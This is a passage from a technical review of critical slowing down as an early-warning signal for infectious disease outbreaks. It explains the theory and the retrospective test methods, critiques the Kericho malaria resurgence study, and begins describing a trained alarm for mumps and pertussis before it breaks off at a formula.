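# Retrospective tests of critical slowing down in infectious disease surveillance data

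## Why case counts should fluctuate more before an epidemic, and how the prediction is tested on old data

Critical slowing down means that a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a threshold. Ecologists, climate scientists and epidemiologists study it because it might reveal an approaching threshold even without a reliable model of the system. For an infectious disease, the threshold is the point at which the disease can start to sustain its own spread. As a disease nears that point, case counts should fluctuate more widely and take longer to settle after each flare-up. An indicator is a statistic of the case series that should change as the threshold nears. The two most common are the variance of the counts and their lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how strongly each count resembles the one before it. A signal is a change in an indicator large enough to pass a stated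 test or alarm level.

Researchers have checked surveillance records of malaria, mumps, pertussis, dengue, plague, measles and COVID-19 to see whether the indicators rose before outbreaks with known dates. Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination*, called empirical studies of slowing down in observed disease scarce. The literature review *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* (2021) notes disagreements among papers on similar diseases. Most earlier work is mathematics and simulation, and researchers took both the prediction and the method for the retrospective tests from it.

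### R, the epidemic threshold and imports

The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes under current conditions. The epidemic threshold is the point R = 1. Below it, chains of infection die out; above it, they can sustain themselves. (Most papers in the field write R0, the value in a wholly susceptible population. Their simplest model ignores immunity, so there the two numbers coincide.)

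A disease can persist below the threshold because travellers or animals keep bringing in infections, each of which starts a new chain of cases. If R is 0.5, an imported case leads to an average of 0.5 cases in the next generation, 0.25 in the one after, and so on, for an average chain of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases. If R is 0.9, the average is 10. Most chains still stop after one or two cases, but a few run very long and raise the average.

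R can rise slowly for years before anyone notices. O'Dea, Park and Drake (2018), in *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, mention falling vaccine uptake, rising birth rates that add susceptible children, and the evolution of more transmissible strains as possible causes. The indicators have something to detect only when R approaches the epidemic threshold slowly, as in these cases.

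### From imported infections to slower recovery

The ecologist Christian Wissel pointed out in 1984 that slowing down could show whether a system was approaching a threshold. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues reviewed the theory and early evidence in *Nature* in 2009 ("Early-warning signals for critical transitions"), with examples from lakes, past climates, epileptic seizures and financial markets. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence*, then worked out the theory for infectious disease. They treated fluctuations as small deviations around a mean that follow a bell curve, an approximation that suits an established disease with many cases but is inaccurate when only a handful of people are infected. Brett, Drake and Rohani (2017), in *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases*, therefore used a model that counts individuals.

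That model includes only three processes. Imported cases arrive at a constant rate h, and each infected person infects others at rate b and recovers at rate g. The average infectious period is therefore 1/g, so each infected person causes b/g infections on average, and R = b/g.

Let n be the mean number of people infected at a given moment. It grows through imports and transmission and shrinks through recovery:

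dn/dt = h + bn − gn = h − g(1 − R)n

The right-hand side is zero when n = (h/g)/(1 − R), so the mean stays constant at that value. Suppose a wedding then adds five infections. The extra people recover at rate g, but each infects R others on average, so the excess shrinks only at the rate g(1 − R), and a fraction exp(−g(1 − R)t) of it remains after time t. The decay time, in which the excess falls to about 37% of its starting size, is 1/(g(1 − R)). As R approaches 1, the decay rate goes to zero and the decay time grows without limit, which is critical slowing down in the strict sense.

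If today's number is above the mean by chance, the expected excess after a time t is today's excess times exp(−g(1 − R)t). That factor is the autocorrelation between two readings a time t apart.

Each infection or recovery changes the number of infected people by one at a random time, which adds variance. At equilibrium, infections and recoveries each occur at the rate gn, so together they add variance at the rate 2gn. A disturbance decays towards the mean at the rate g(1 − R). Variance is a squared quantity, so it decays twice as fast, and a variance V shrinks at the rate 2g(1 − R)V. The variance is steady when it is added and removed at the same rate, which gives V = n/(1 − R), or (h/g)/(1 − R)².

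Take an infectious period of 7 days and one import per infectious period, so that h/g = 1:

| R | Mean number infected | Variance | Decay time | Autocorrelation between readings a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 days | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 14 days | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 | 35 days | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 70 days | 0.90 |

Between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, the variance grows 25-fold and the decay time fivefold. The autocorrelation changes less because it cannot exceed 1. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 2/2 at R = 0.5 and 10/10 at R = 0.9. In general it equals 1/√(h/g), which does not depend on R, so the numbers fluctuate no more relative to their mean near the threshold than far from it.

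### What the mean already shows

The table also supports the main objection to the whole approach, which is that the mean may give as much warning as variance and autocorrelation. Ecologists adopted these indicators because, as Dakos explains, a lake or a fishery may look much the same until it tips, so the mean gives little warning. For a disease below the threshold, however, the mean rises fivefold between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, and it is easy to monitor. O’Dea and Drake (2018), in *Disentangling reporting and disease transmission*, wrote that variance and autocorrelation have "no obvious advantage" over a rolling mean in these simple models. The formulas support this, because the mean number infected is the import rate multiplied by the decay time. With steady imports, the mean therefore rises in proportion to the decay time, so it already tracks the slowing down.

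Brett, O’Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, simulated 20-year records of a disease whose R rose from 0 to 1 and compared them with records in which R stayed constant. They scored ten indicators on how well each distinguished the two kinds of record. The mean did as well as the variance, and both scored nearly perfectly unless reporting was extremely erratic.

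An indicator is therefore useful only if it provides information that the mean does not. It could do so in two situations, when imports change and when reporting changes. If the import rate doubles while R stays constant, the mean and variance both double, but the autocorrelation and decay time do not change. When reporting changes, whether an indicator adds information depends on the indicator.

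### New cases instead of people infected

All the formulas so far describe the number of people infected at one moment, but surveillance systems count newly reported cases. Doctors report cases when they diagnose them, and a health agency adds up the reports by week or month. Nobody records when each patient stopped being infectious, so the reports can't be used to count how many people were infected at a given moment.

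O'Dea and Drake derived the corresponding formulas for case reports, assuming that diagnosed patients stop infecting others. With the 7-day infectious period and weekly import used above, the mean number of weekly cases is again 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, and the variance is almost the same as before, at 3.7 and 97. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the weekly counts is noticeably lower than before, at 0.33 and 0.84, because the week in which a case is counted depends partly on chance. The decay time does not change, but it now has to be estimated from how the autocorrelation falls over several lags, which is harder than estimating a single number.

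Case reports are also incomplete. Suppose that the authorities hear of half of all cases while R rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose next that R stays at 0.9 throughout while the reported share climbs from 10% to 50%, perhaps because a new test has come into use. O'Dea and Drake simulated both situations, and their formulas give these values:

| | Transmission rises, reporting steady | Reporting rises, transmission steady |
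|---|---|---|
| Mean weekly reports | 1 → 5 | 1 → 5 |
| Variance | 1.4 → 27 | 1.9 → 27 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.22 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.76 |
| Decay time | 14 → 70 days | 70 → 70 days |

Better reporting alone raises the mean, variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of case reports, and only the decay time distinguishes it from an approaching epidemic. Brett and colleagues suggested in 2017 that better reporting would raise the mean but not the autocorrelation, so a rise in both would be stronger evidence of emergence. This is wrong for the usual lag-1 autocorrelation of case reports, and a test that relies on a joint rise can give a false warning of an epidemic when a new laboratory improves reporting.

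O'Dea and Drake also proposed a statistic that is unaffected by the share of cases that are reported. This statistic, the normalised second factorial moment, measures how strongly cases cluster within a reporting period. On a single simulated series it was close to useless, because its estimates varied about five times as widely as the change it was supposed to detect. They had to average 1,000 series to get a reliable estimate, and few real surveillance systems have that many comparable records.

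Brett, O'Dea and colleagues found that the correlation-based indicators work best when the reporting period is longer than the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in one patient and in the person whom that patient infects. With shorter periods, the two cases are less likely to fall into neighbouring reports. Measles and pertussis have serial intervals longer than a week, so weekly reporting periods are too short for them.

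*Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* (Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, 2020) treats new cases as random events whose variance equals their mean. Under this assumption, the variance of new cases and the variance of the number of people infected both rise before a disease emerges. Before elimination, the variance of new cases falls along with the mean, while the variance of the number infected rises, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. A fall in the variance of case counts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the disease was emerging or nearing elimination.

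### What the prediction takes for granted

The formulas hold when R is fixed and case counts have settled into a steady pattern. R rises before an epidemic, so the argument works only if R changes slowly compared with the time case counts take to settle. That time grows as R approaches the threshold. In the example above, the decay time is 70 days at R = 0.9 and 700 days at R = 0.99. No real change in transmission is slow enough for case counts to keep up all the way, so the indicators must lag behind their theoretical values just before the threshold, where they matter most. Brett and colleagues saw this lag in their 2017 simulations, and it was worse when R rose faster.

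The counts must also be fluctuating around a stable baseline when the record begins, so a record that starts while the disease is still subsiding from an earlier wave does not qualify.

Imported cases must also arrive at a steady rate. If an outbreak in a neighbouring country doubles the number of infected travellers, it doubles the variance of case counts at home without changing R. If imports come in bursts, such as at holidays, case counts in consecutive weeks will be similar for reasons unrelated to local transmission. The last condition is steady reporting, and the table on reporting shows what happens when it fails.

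The model also assumes that susceptible people are plentiful and all alike. Brett and colleagues tested the first assumption by simulation. In a population of 100 with immunity lasting 5 or 25 years, the indicators barely responded to R, but in large populations they behaved much as expected from the formulas. The model leaves out superspreading, where a few people cause most infections, and Brett and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Seasonal transmission seems to be less of a problem. *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* (Miller, O'Dea and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations in which slowing down still preceded emergence when transmission varied with the seasons.

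O'Dea and colleagues showed that, for many vaccine-preventable diseases, the autocorrelation of the number of infected people almost always tracks the distance to the epidemic threshold, while the autocorrelation of the number of susceptible people does not. Births replenish the susceptible population slowly whether or not an epidemic is near, so its autocorrelation is always high. This result is good for outbreak warning because surveillance tracks cases.

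### The steps of a retrospective test

A retrospective test uses a case series that ends in a known outbreak. The analyst first chooses a stretch of the series that stops before the outbreak takes off, because the variance rises in the first weeks of an epidemic whether or not there was an earlier warning sign. Choosing that end point takes hindsight that health officers would not have had at the time. The analyst also chooses the reporting period. Using measles reports from California, Brett and colleagues showed in 2018 that pooling weekly counts into fortnightly or four-weekly totals changed both the size of the variance and its trend.

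The next step is detrending, which subtracts a smoothed average so that only the fluctuations remain. Otherwise, a steady climb in counts from 1 to 10 within the stretch would add to the variance and make neighbouring weeks look alike because they are at similar points in the climb. O'Regan and Drake smoothed with a moving average that gives nearby weeks more weight than distant ones. Much of the result depends on the bandwidth, which sets how many weeks count as nearby. With a narrow bandwidth, the average follows the data so closely that subtracting it removes the slow fluctuations one is looking for, while a wide bandwidth leaves part of the trend in. O'Regan and Drake could check their bandwidth against the fluctuations of their own model. Researchers working with real records can't do this, so they can only repeat the analysis with several bandwidths and see whether the result holds.

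The analyst then computes the indicator in a rolling window, a stretch of recent data that moves forward in time. A long window gives steadier estimates but mixes weeks with different values of R. In one of the 2017 simulations, R rose from 0 to 2 in ten years, and it differed by 0.38 between the two ends of a 100-week window. O'Regan and Drake used a window half as long as the whole series. Some studies centre the window on each date, so that it includes later weeks. That is acceptable for describing the past but impossible in a live system, which has no data from later weeks.

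The result is a new series with one value of the indicator for each position of the window. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, measures how consistently the series rises or falls. Suppose that five successive values of the variance are 2.1, 2.4, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.5. In nine of the ten pairs the later value is higher, and in one (2.4 followed by 2.2) it is lower, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A tau of 1 would mean an unbroken rise, and a tau near 0 would mean no consistent direction.

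A tau of 0.8 may mean very little. Two neighbouring windows of 100 weeks share 99 of them, so the indicator changes smoothly even when no threshold is approaching, and smooth changes often look like a trend. The ordinary significance test for Kendall's tau assumes independent values, so it finds far too many of these apparent trends significant. A null model avoids this problem by comparing the real tau with those of artificial series that have no approaching threshold but go through the same detrending, windowing and ranking. If 30% of the artificial series reach a tau of 0.8, the same value in the real data is unremarkable.

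The result of a test depends on its null model. O'Regan and Drake simulated a disease held at constant vaccination coverage. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues set R to zero, so that all cases were imported. They acknowledged that this made the comparison easy, but found no qualitative difference when they repeated it with R = 0.5. In a retrospective test, the null model should share the features of the real series that could imitate a signal, including its seasonality and any known change in reporting. A series of independent random numbers would be much too easy a comparison because it lacks these features.

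### Scoring the indicators

A single record that ends in an outbreak can show at most that an indicator rose beforehand. Judging whether the rise means anything also requires records without outbreaks. Dakos notes that indicators can miss a transition when conditions changed too fast or the series was too short to estimate autocorrelation. They can also raise a false alarm by chance or because outside disturbances changed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated the rates of such errors and found that they could be severe for common indicators, even under favourable assumptions.

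Retrospective tests commonly use four scores. Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that a signal preceded. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet places or periods in which a signal appeared anyway. Lead time is the time between the first lasting signal and the outbreak. The AUC (area under the curve) is the area under a graph of sensitivity against the false alarm rate. It equals the chance that an indicator ranks a random pre-outbreak series above a random quiet one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

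In an invented example of nine districts, four later had outbreaks, and their values of Kendall's tau for the variance were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. The other five stayed quiet, with values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.5. If any tau above 0.5 counts as a signal, three of the four outbreak districts had one, a sensitivity of 75%, and so did one of the five quiet districts, a false alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 detects all four outbreaks but produces false alarms in three of the five quiet districts. Raising it to 0.85 removes every false alarm but misses three outbreaks.

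Computing the AUC doesn't require choosing an alarm level. There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair an outbreak district with a quiet one. The outbreak district with a value of 0.9 outranks all five quiet ones, those with 0.7 and 0.6 outrank four each, and the one with 0.1 outranks two. The outbreak district ranks higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the indicator tends to fall before outbreaks.

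AUCs from simulations need careful interpretation. In the 2018 simulations, when the infectious period and reporting period were both a week and reporting was otherwise regular, the AUC of the correlation-based indicators was 1.000 if every case was reported and 0.831 if about one case in 21 was. Those records ran for 20 years, with R rising steadily throughout. O'Regan and Drake, whose simulated transition to emergence took ten years in one of their two models, found emergence much harder to detect than elimination. The AUC also does not measure what proportion of alarms would be correct in practice, which depends on how rare outbreaks are as well.

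A single tau computed over the whole period before an outbreak doesn't show when the warning began, so it can't give a lead time. To find the lead time, the analyst recomputes the indicator for each week, using only the data available up to then, and notes when it passes the alarm level and stays past it until the outbreak. If the signal appears in week 20, lapses, returns in week 40 and stays until an outbreak in week 52, the lead time is 12 weeks. Some scoring rules ignore the signal in week 20, though a health officer at the time could not have known that it would lapse.

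Even a correct lead time can make an indicator look more useful than it is, because an outbreak may not start as soon as R passes 1. Imports are rare and many chains of transmission die out by chance, so R can stay above 1 for some time before one chain takes off. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) calculated how long such waits last in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*. A period without outbreaks, even with imports arriving, therefore does not show that R is below 1. A signal can also come weeks before an outbreak but after R has passed 1, too late to help keep R below 1.

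## Malaria in Kericho, Kenya: ten indicators before the 1993 resurgence

Kericho is a tea-growing district in the highlands of western Kenya, about 80 km from the Lake Victoria basin, where malaria is common all year. The highlands are almost too cold for the disease. Shanks, Hay and colleagues (2005), in *Malaria in Kenya's Western Highlands*, explain that at 18°C the parasite takes 56 days to mature inside a mosquito, and only about 0.3% of mosquitoes live that long. At 22°C the parasite matures in less than three weeks, and 15% of mosquitoes survive that period. The average temperature on the tea estates is 18.7°C, so malaria spreads there mainly in the middle of the year, after the long rains and before the cool weather of July.

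Soldiers brought epidemics to the estates during the Second World War. Starting in 1948, a plantation doctor ended them with preventive drugs and insecticide. From 1960 to 1980, while the drug chloroquine still worked, malaria was no longer a major problem, and most cases were in travellers returning from the lake. The disease then returned, and April 1993 had two and a half times as many cases as any earlier month.

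In *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, Harris, Hay and Drake (2020) used the hospital records for the first test of critical slowing down on real data for a vector-borne disease, one that insects or similar animals carry between people. Kericho seemed to suit the theory. The company hospital examined blood smears from patients with suspected malaria, and the number of people entitled to its care stayed the same. Harris and colleagues also accepted a gradual cause for the resurgence, the spread of parasites resistant to chloroquine.

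### Ten indicators and 10,000 shuffled records

The data are monthly malaria cases from January 1965 to November 2002. Harris and colleagues write that the cases come from two fairly isolated plantations, but *Data from: Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (2024), the public version of their data, lists the source as the inpatient records of a single company, Unilever Tea Kenya. The counts therefore include only people ill enough to be admitted to hospital.

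Harris and colleagues tested the 137 months from December 1981 to April 1993. They assumed that chloroquine was fully effective until the first date, and treated the second as the month when the disease crossed the epidemic threshold. After detrending the data, they computed ten indicators in a rolling window with a bandwidth of 40 months, long enough to reduce the influence of the yearly cycle, and measured the trend in each with Kendall's tau.

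For a null model, they shuffled the 137 monthly counts into a random order 10,000 times and put each shuffled series through the same steps. The p-value of an indicator is the share of shuffled series whose tau was at least as extreme as that of the real series. They also repeated the analysis as a health officer might have done it, first with the data up to April 1985 and then adding one month at a time. The table gives the results for the whole period, and its last column shows whether the p-value fell below 0.05 at any point in the 96 months of the month-by-month analysis.

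| Indicator | What it measures | Tau | p-value | Ever below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average number of cases | 1.000 | 0.157 | No |
| Variance | Width of the fluctuations | 0.791 | 0.039 | Yes |
| First difference of variance | Change in variance from one month to the next | 0.461 | 0.153 | Yes |
| Autocovariance | How far neighbouring months deviate from the mean together | 0.890 | 0.008 | Yes |
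| Lag-1 autocorrelation | Autocovariance rescaled by the variance | 0.739 | 0.064 | Yes |
| Decay time | Speed of recovery, calculated from the lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.739 | 0.033 | Yes |
| Index of dispersion | Variance divided by the mean | 0.709 | 0.063 | No |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 0.537 | 0.168 | No |
| Skewness | Asymmetry of the fluctuations | 0.145 | 0.415 | No |
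| Kurtosis | Weight of extreme values | −0.017 | 0.505 | No |

Nine of the ten indicators rose, and Harris and colleagues report signals from five. Of those five, only variance, autocovariance and decay time still had a p-value below 0.05 at the end of the period.

The decay time and the lag-1 autocorrelation have the same tau because the decay time is calculated from the autocorrelation and always increases with it. However, only the decay time has a p-value below 0.05, and this difference must come from the shuffled series. The decay time formula replaces negative autocorrelations with zero, and shuffled data produce many negative values, so this probably lowered its p-value. If so, the decay time adds no evidence about malaria beyond what the autocorrelation gives.

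The mean rose almost without interruption, with a tau of 1.000, but its p-value is 0.157. Tau cannot exceed 1, so about one in six shuffled series must have had the same tau, at least to three decimals. A perfect trend can easily arise by chance here because the record is little more than three bandwidths long. The mean could therefore hardly have reached a lower p-value, however steeply cases had climbed. This means the lower p-values of variance and autocovariance are not evidence that these indicators gave more warning than a simple average of cases.

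In the month-by-month results, the first difference of variance was the first indicator with a low p-value, in late 1987, about 65 months before April 1993. Its p-value rose again after a few months and stayed high. In April 1991, 24 months ahead, the p-values of the autocorrelation, decay time, autocovariance and variance all began to fall sharply. The p-value of the autocovariance fell below 0.05 fifteen months before April 1993, and that of the variance only four months before. The p-value of the autocorrelation also fell below 0.05 at some point but had risen to 0.064 by the end.

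*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks*, a systematic review, gives the lead time in Kericho as 6 to 24 months. The upper figure fits the point when p-values began to fall sharply, but the first lasting signal came 15 months before the resurgence for autocovariance and four months before it for variance.

### What shuffling removes

Harris and colleagues chose shuffling because they had a single record and no way to replicate it. Shuffling a series preserves the size of its fluctuations but removes their order, including any tendency of one month to resemble the months before it. Malaria counts have this tendency whether or not a threshold is near. Chaves, Hashizume and colleagues (2011), in *Regime shifts and heterogeneous trends in malaria time series from Western Kenya*, found that the Kericho counts were best described by a model in which each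 month depends on the two months before it and on the same season a year earlier. Cases also tended to follow rainfall and sea temperature cycles in the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

Suppose, for example, that R never changes, but one unusually wet year in the second half of the record doubles the number of cases. The variance rises in that part of the record. Shuffling scatters the twelve wet months over more than eleven years, so the variance of a shuffled series rarely rises in the same way, and the real record looks exceptional. But a single wet year could easily fall late in the record by chance. The p-value is too low because shuffling treats that year as twelve unrelated wet months.

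The size of the error depends on how long the resemblance between months lasts. Similarity between neighbouring months probably adds little error, because a 40-month bandwidth smooths the indicators over a much longer span. Patterns lasting a year or longer are a greater problem. Childs and Boots (2010) note in *The interaction of seasonal forcing and immunity and the resonance dynamics of malaria* that malaria in Kericho seemed to follow a three-year cycle between 1966 and 1998. The test period covers fewer than four such cycles, so a strong cycle near the end could look like a lasting trend.

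For a fairer null model, one could fit a model such as that of Chaves and colleagues to the quiet years, simulate thousands of series from it, and analyze them the same way. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* used null models fitted to each country's data. Without such a comparison, a low p-value in Kericho shows that the order of the months mattered, but not that R was approaching 1.

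### Ten indicators in each of 96 months

Harris and colleagues calculated 960 p-values, one for each of ten indicators in each of 96 months, and counted an indicator among the five successes if its p-value fell below 0.05 in any month. If the indicators were independent and no threshold was near, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40% in a given month and higher over all 96 months. The first difference of variance was significant early and then not significant for more than four years, as a false alarm would be.

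Because the indicators are not independent, the chance of a false signal somewhere in the table is below 40%, but several signals together are also weaker evidence. Autocovariance is roughly the variance multiplied by the autocorrelation, and the decay time is a transformed autocorrelation. The three indicators that passed at the end therefore represent at most two findings, a rise in variance and a rise in autocorrelation between months.

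The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For ten indicators at a single date, the threshold becomes 0.005, slightly below the lowest p-value in the table, 0.008. This correction is too strict for indicators that overlap so much, and autocovariance might well pass a more suitable one. Harris and colleagues left the matter to later studies. The public dataset already allows a better check, because it includes the tau of every indicator for each of the 10,000 shuffled series. Anyone could count how often three or more indicators pass together by chance, although the count would have the same weakness as the shuffling it relies on.

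### Epidemics before the 1993 outbreak

Harris and colleagues placed the threshold at the month of the outbreak and did not estimate R, although they acknowledge that an outbreak comes some time after R has passed 1, when enough susceptible people have accumulated. They also write that further tests need a way, which the Kericho test lacked, to determine when the disease reached the threshold, either from a fitted model or from independent information.

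Other studies of the same estates put the return of epidemics before 1993. Malakooti, Biomndo and Shanks (1998), in *Reemergence of epidemic malaria in the highlands of western Kenya*, found epidemics almost every year from 1990 to 1997 in the records of a tea company's hospital. Shanks and colleagues (2005) wrote that annual epidemics began in 1990 at one of two neighbouring plantations, and that the other had epidemic peaks as early as 1981. The inpatient registers of the first plantation start in 1965, so they are probably the source of the series Harris and colleagues analysed.

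If R was already above 1 during the 1990 transmission season, the fall in p-values from April 1991 and the signals from autocovariance in January 1992 and variance in December 1992 all came after it crossed that threshold. The only signal before 1990 was the one that lapsed. The later signals would still have preceded the largest outbreak, which could be useful to a hospital ordering drugs. But variance also rises once epidemics start to recur, and critical slowing down isn't needed to explain that.

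Harris and colleagues found little change in their results when they replaced Kendall's tau with another rank correlation or varied the bandwidth and the threshold date, but the ranges they tested were narrow. The public dataset lists bandwidths from 35 to 45 months and threshold dates from April 1992 to April 1994, so none of the alternative dates goes back to 1990.

The period also seems to include April 1993, the month of the spike. Such a spike strongly affects the variance, and shuffling moves it from the very end of the record to a random position. This could lower the final p-values, but it can't explain the signals from 1992, which used only earlier data.

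Kericho may have crossed the threshold more than once. Hay, Noor and colleagues (2002), in *Clinical Epidemiology of Malaria in the Highlands of Western Kenya*, examined two decades of admissions at three high-altitude hospitals and concluded that malaria there was seasonal and moderately common. Most people had assumed it was unstable. If malaria regularly sustained its own spread for part of each year, then every year R rose above 1 and fell below it again. In the simulations, even those with seasonal transmission, the disease reached the threshold gradually.

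### Drug resistance or warming

The test assumes that the resurgence had a gradual cause, but the cause is disputed. Shanks and colleagues argued for chloroquine resistance. The quiet decades coincided with the years when chloroquine worked, and the share of malaria inpatients who died rose from 1.3% in 1965–1972 to 6% in 1990–1998, although the quality of care had not declined. In something close to a natural experiment, the first plantation switched its outpatients from chloroquine to another drug in 1999 and had no epidemic in 2002, when the neighbouring plantation and the surrounding district did.

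The timing of chloroquine resistance is less certain. Doctors first documented it in Kenya in 1979, but a 1985 survey found that parasites in the district next to Kericho were still sensitive to the drug. By 1996, half of the infections in children did not clear within seven days of chloroquine treatment. Most of the change on the estates may therefore have come after 1985, so the approach to the threshold may have been shorter than the test period. Harris and colleagues cite *Meteorologic Influences on Plasmodium falciparum Malaria in the Highland Tea Estates* (Shanks, Hay and colleagues, 2002) for their start date of December 1981. That article attributes much of the resurgence to resistance but gives no date for when resistance began.

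The same 2002 article found no significant trend in temperature or rainfall between 1966 and 1995 and concluded that climate had not caused the resurgence. Later work undermined the temperature result. In *Temperature and Malaria Trends in Highland East Africa* (2011), Stern, Gething and colleagues, including Hay and Shanks, found significant warming in newer editions of the climate database where the older edition showed none. *Raised temperatures over the Kericho tea estates*, a study of the local climate record, describes the debate as heated and highly polarised.

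Alonso, Bouma and Pascual (2010), in *Epidemic malaria and warmer temperatures in recent decades*, estimated how much of the rise in malaria warming could explain. They fitted a model of malaria in mosquitoes and people to Kericho cases up to 1985, then projected it forward with and without the observed warming of about 1°C in 30 years. The seasonal peaks were typically eight times larger with warming than without it, but still usually smaller than the real ones, so something else must have contributed. In about a third of the fitted versions of the model, the share of people infected jumped sharply between 18 and 20°C. Alonso and colleagues concluded that seasonal temperature swings would have taken Kericho across this range more than once.

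Warming and drug resistance may also have worked together. Artzy-Randrup, Alonso and Pascual point out in *Transmission Intensity and Drug Resistance in Malaria Population Dynamics* (2010) that warming can do little harm while an effective drug is available, and their model suggests that warmer temperatures helped resistance spread faster.

Whether resistance or warming was the main cause matters little for the Kericho test, because both are gradual. It matters more for the start of the period, because if warming was important, R may have begun to rise before December 1981, in which case the supposedly stable baseline was already changing.

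Drug resistance also complicates the data, which are hospital admissions. When chloroquine stops working, more infections become severe enough for admission, even if no more people are infected. In 2002, Shanks and colleagues named greater severity as one possible reason for the rise in admissions. Harris and colleagues argued that reporting errors were unlikely to have changed systematically, because the population entitled to care stayed constant. That argument doesn't cover a change in the share of infections that reach the hospital, which affects the data in the same way as better reporting. Estimating the decay time over several lags could distinguish such a change from rising transmission, but Harris and colleagues used only the first lag.

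Resistance in the lowlands could also have increased the number of infected travellers. Harris and colleagues call Kericho a nearly closed system, but tea pickers get a month's leave each year to visit their families, many of whom live near the lake. Malakooti and colleagues found that only 8% of 244 malaria inpatients in June 1997 had recently been to a malarious area, so by then most infections were local. There is no comparable figure for the 1980s, when the signals should have been building up.

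### Records that could have served as a comparison

The test covers one site and one outbreak, so it gives no false alarm rate. The Kericho record could have supplied a first estimate, because it includes 203 months before December 1981 when malaria was under control, a longer span than the test period. Running the same ten indicators over those months would show how often they pass the 0.05 threshold when no resurgence follows. Low case numbers would make the estimates noisy, but the hospital and local climate would be the same.

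Chaves and colleagues compared Kericho's records with those of four other hospitals in the region, three of which have records covering the whole test period. Kapsabet is at about the same altitude as Kericho, while Maseno and Kendu Bay are lower and nearer the lake. They looked for abrupt changes in the behaviour of each series and found none at Kapsabet or Kendu Bay. At Maseno the fluctuations became smaller after a change in 1989. In Kericho they became larger, but the method placed the change in June 1997, four years after the outbreak that Harris and colleagues used. The method detects changes of any kind and doesn't estimate when R passed 1, so it can't date the threshold.

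None of the three hospitals is a perfect control. Staff there could not guarantee that a blood smear had confirmed every case, and malaria at Kapsabet also increased later in the 1990s. Comparing the hospitals' records with Kericho's would still show whether rising variance and autocorrelation in the 1980s were specific to Kericho or common across western Kenya. No one seems to have published that comparison, or any other reanalysis of the Kericho test, since 2020.

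## Mumps in England and pertussis in the United States: an alarm trained on simulated epidemics

The Kericho test applied ten indicators to one record and had no rule for combining them into a single warning. In *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, Brett and Rohani (2020) combined eight indicators into a score between 0 and 1 and fixed the level at which the score counts as an alarm. They applied this rule to mumps in 157 areas of England and to pertussis (whooping cough) in the 48 contiguous US states and Washington, DC. Some of these places had only a small outbreak or no resurgence, so the tests could reveal false alarms as well as correct ones.

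Brett and Rohani set both the score and the alarm level using simulated epidemics. This guards against the temptation in any retrospective test to adjust indicators and windows until something rises before an outbreak whose date is already known.

### Ten thousand simulated records

The simulations used an SEIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. Infected people spent an average of 13 days exposed and 6 days infectious, which are realistic durations for mumps. They then had lifelong immunity. Some infections came from outside the population.

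Each simulation lasted 20 years. Brett and Rohani discarded the first ten, when conditions were held constant so that the counts could settle. R then followed a random path for the remaining ten years. In 5,000 simulations it started below 1 and reached 1 at the end of the simulation. In the other 5,000 it wandered around its starting value without an overall trend and never reached 1. (A figure caption gives the number of parameter sets as 100,000, but the text gives 10,000 simulations.) The simulations differed in population size, the share of cases reported, the import rate, the starting value of R and the shape of its path. Each produced a series of weekly case reports with random reporting errors.

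In each simulation, only R changed systematically, so the alarm learned to distinguish a rising R from a steady one, but not from better reporting or more imported cases. Brett and Rohani tested how much this mattered by letting the population, the share of cases reported and the import rate drift. The alarm performed worse, and retraining it on the drifting data helped little. *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* cites this result as evidence of a serious limitation. Indicators that easily distinguish an approaching threshold from a steady state can perform poorly when the comparison series is also changing.

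The alarm's performance depended less on how R rose. Waning immunity makes R rise quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas an evolving pathogen makes it rise faster and faster. An alarm trained on a mixture of both did about as well on each kind as an alarm trained on that kind alone.

### From eight indicators to one score

The algorithm first adds the weekly reports into four-week totals, then computes eight indicators from them. Two are autocorrelations, one between neighbouring totals and one between totals two periods apart. The other six are the mean, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, index of dispersion, skewness and kurtosis of the counts. The weight of each count decays exponentially with age, which worked better in preliminary trials than a uniform window. The best half-life was 156 weeks, so a count from three years ago has half the weight of a current one.

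At each point, the calculation uses only data up to that point, so a health agency could run it in real time. But in a long record, the information it uses is on average 156/ln 2 = 225 weeks old (more than four years). The indicators therefore respond late if R changes quickly, and they can stay high for years after a single large outbreak.

The algorithm then turns the eight indicators into a risk score D:

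D = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁Θ₁ + … + w₈Θ₈)))

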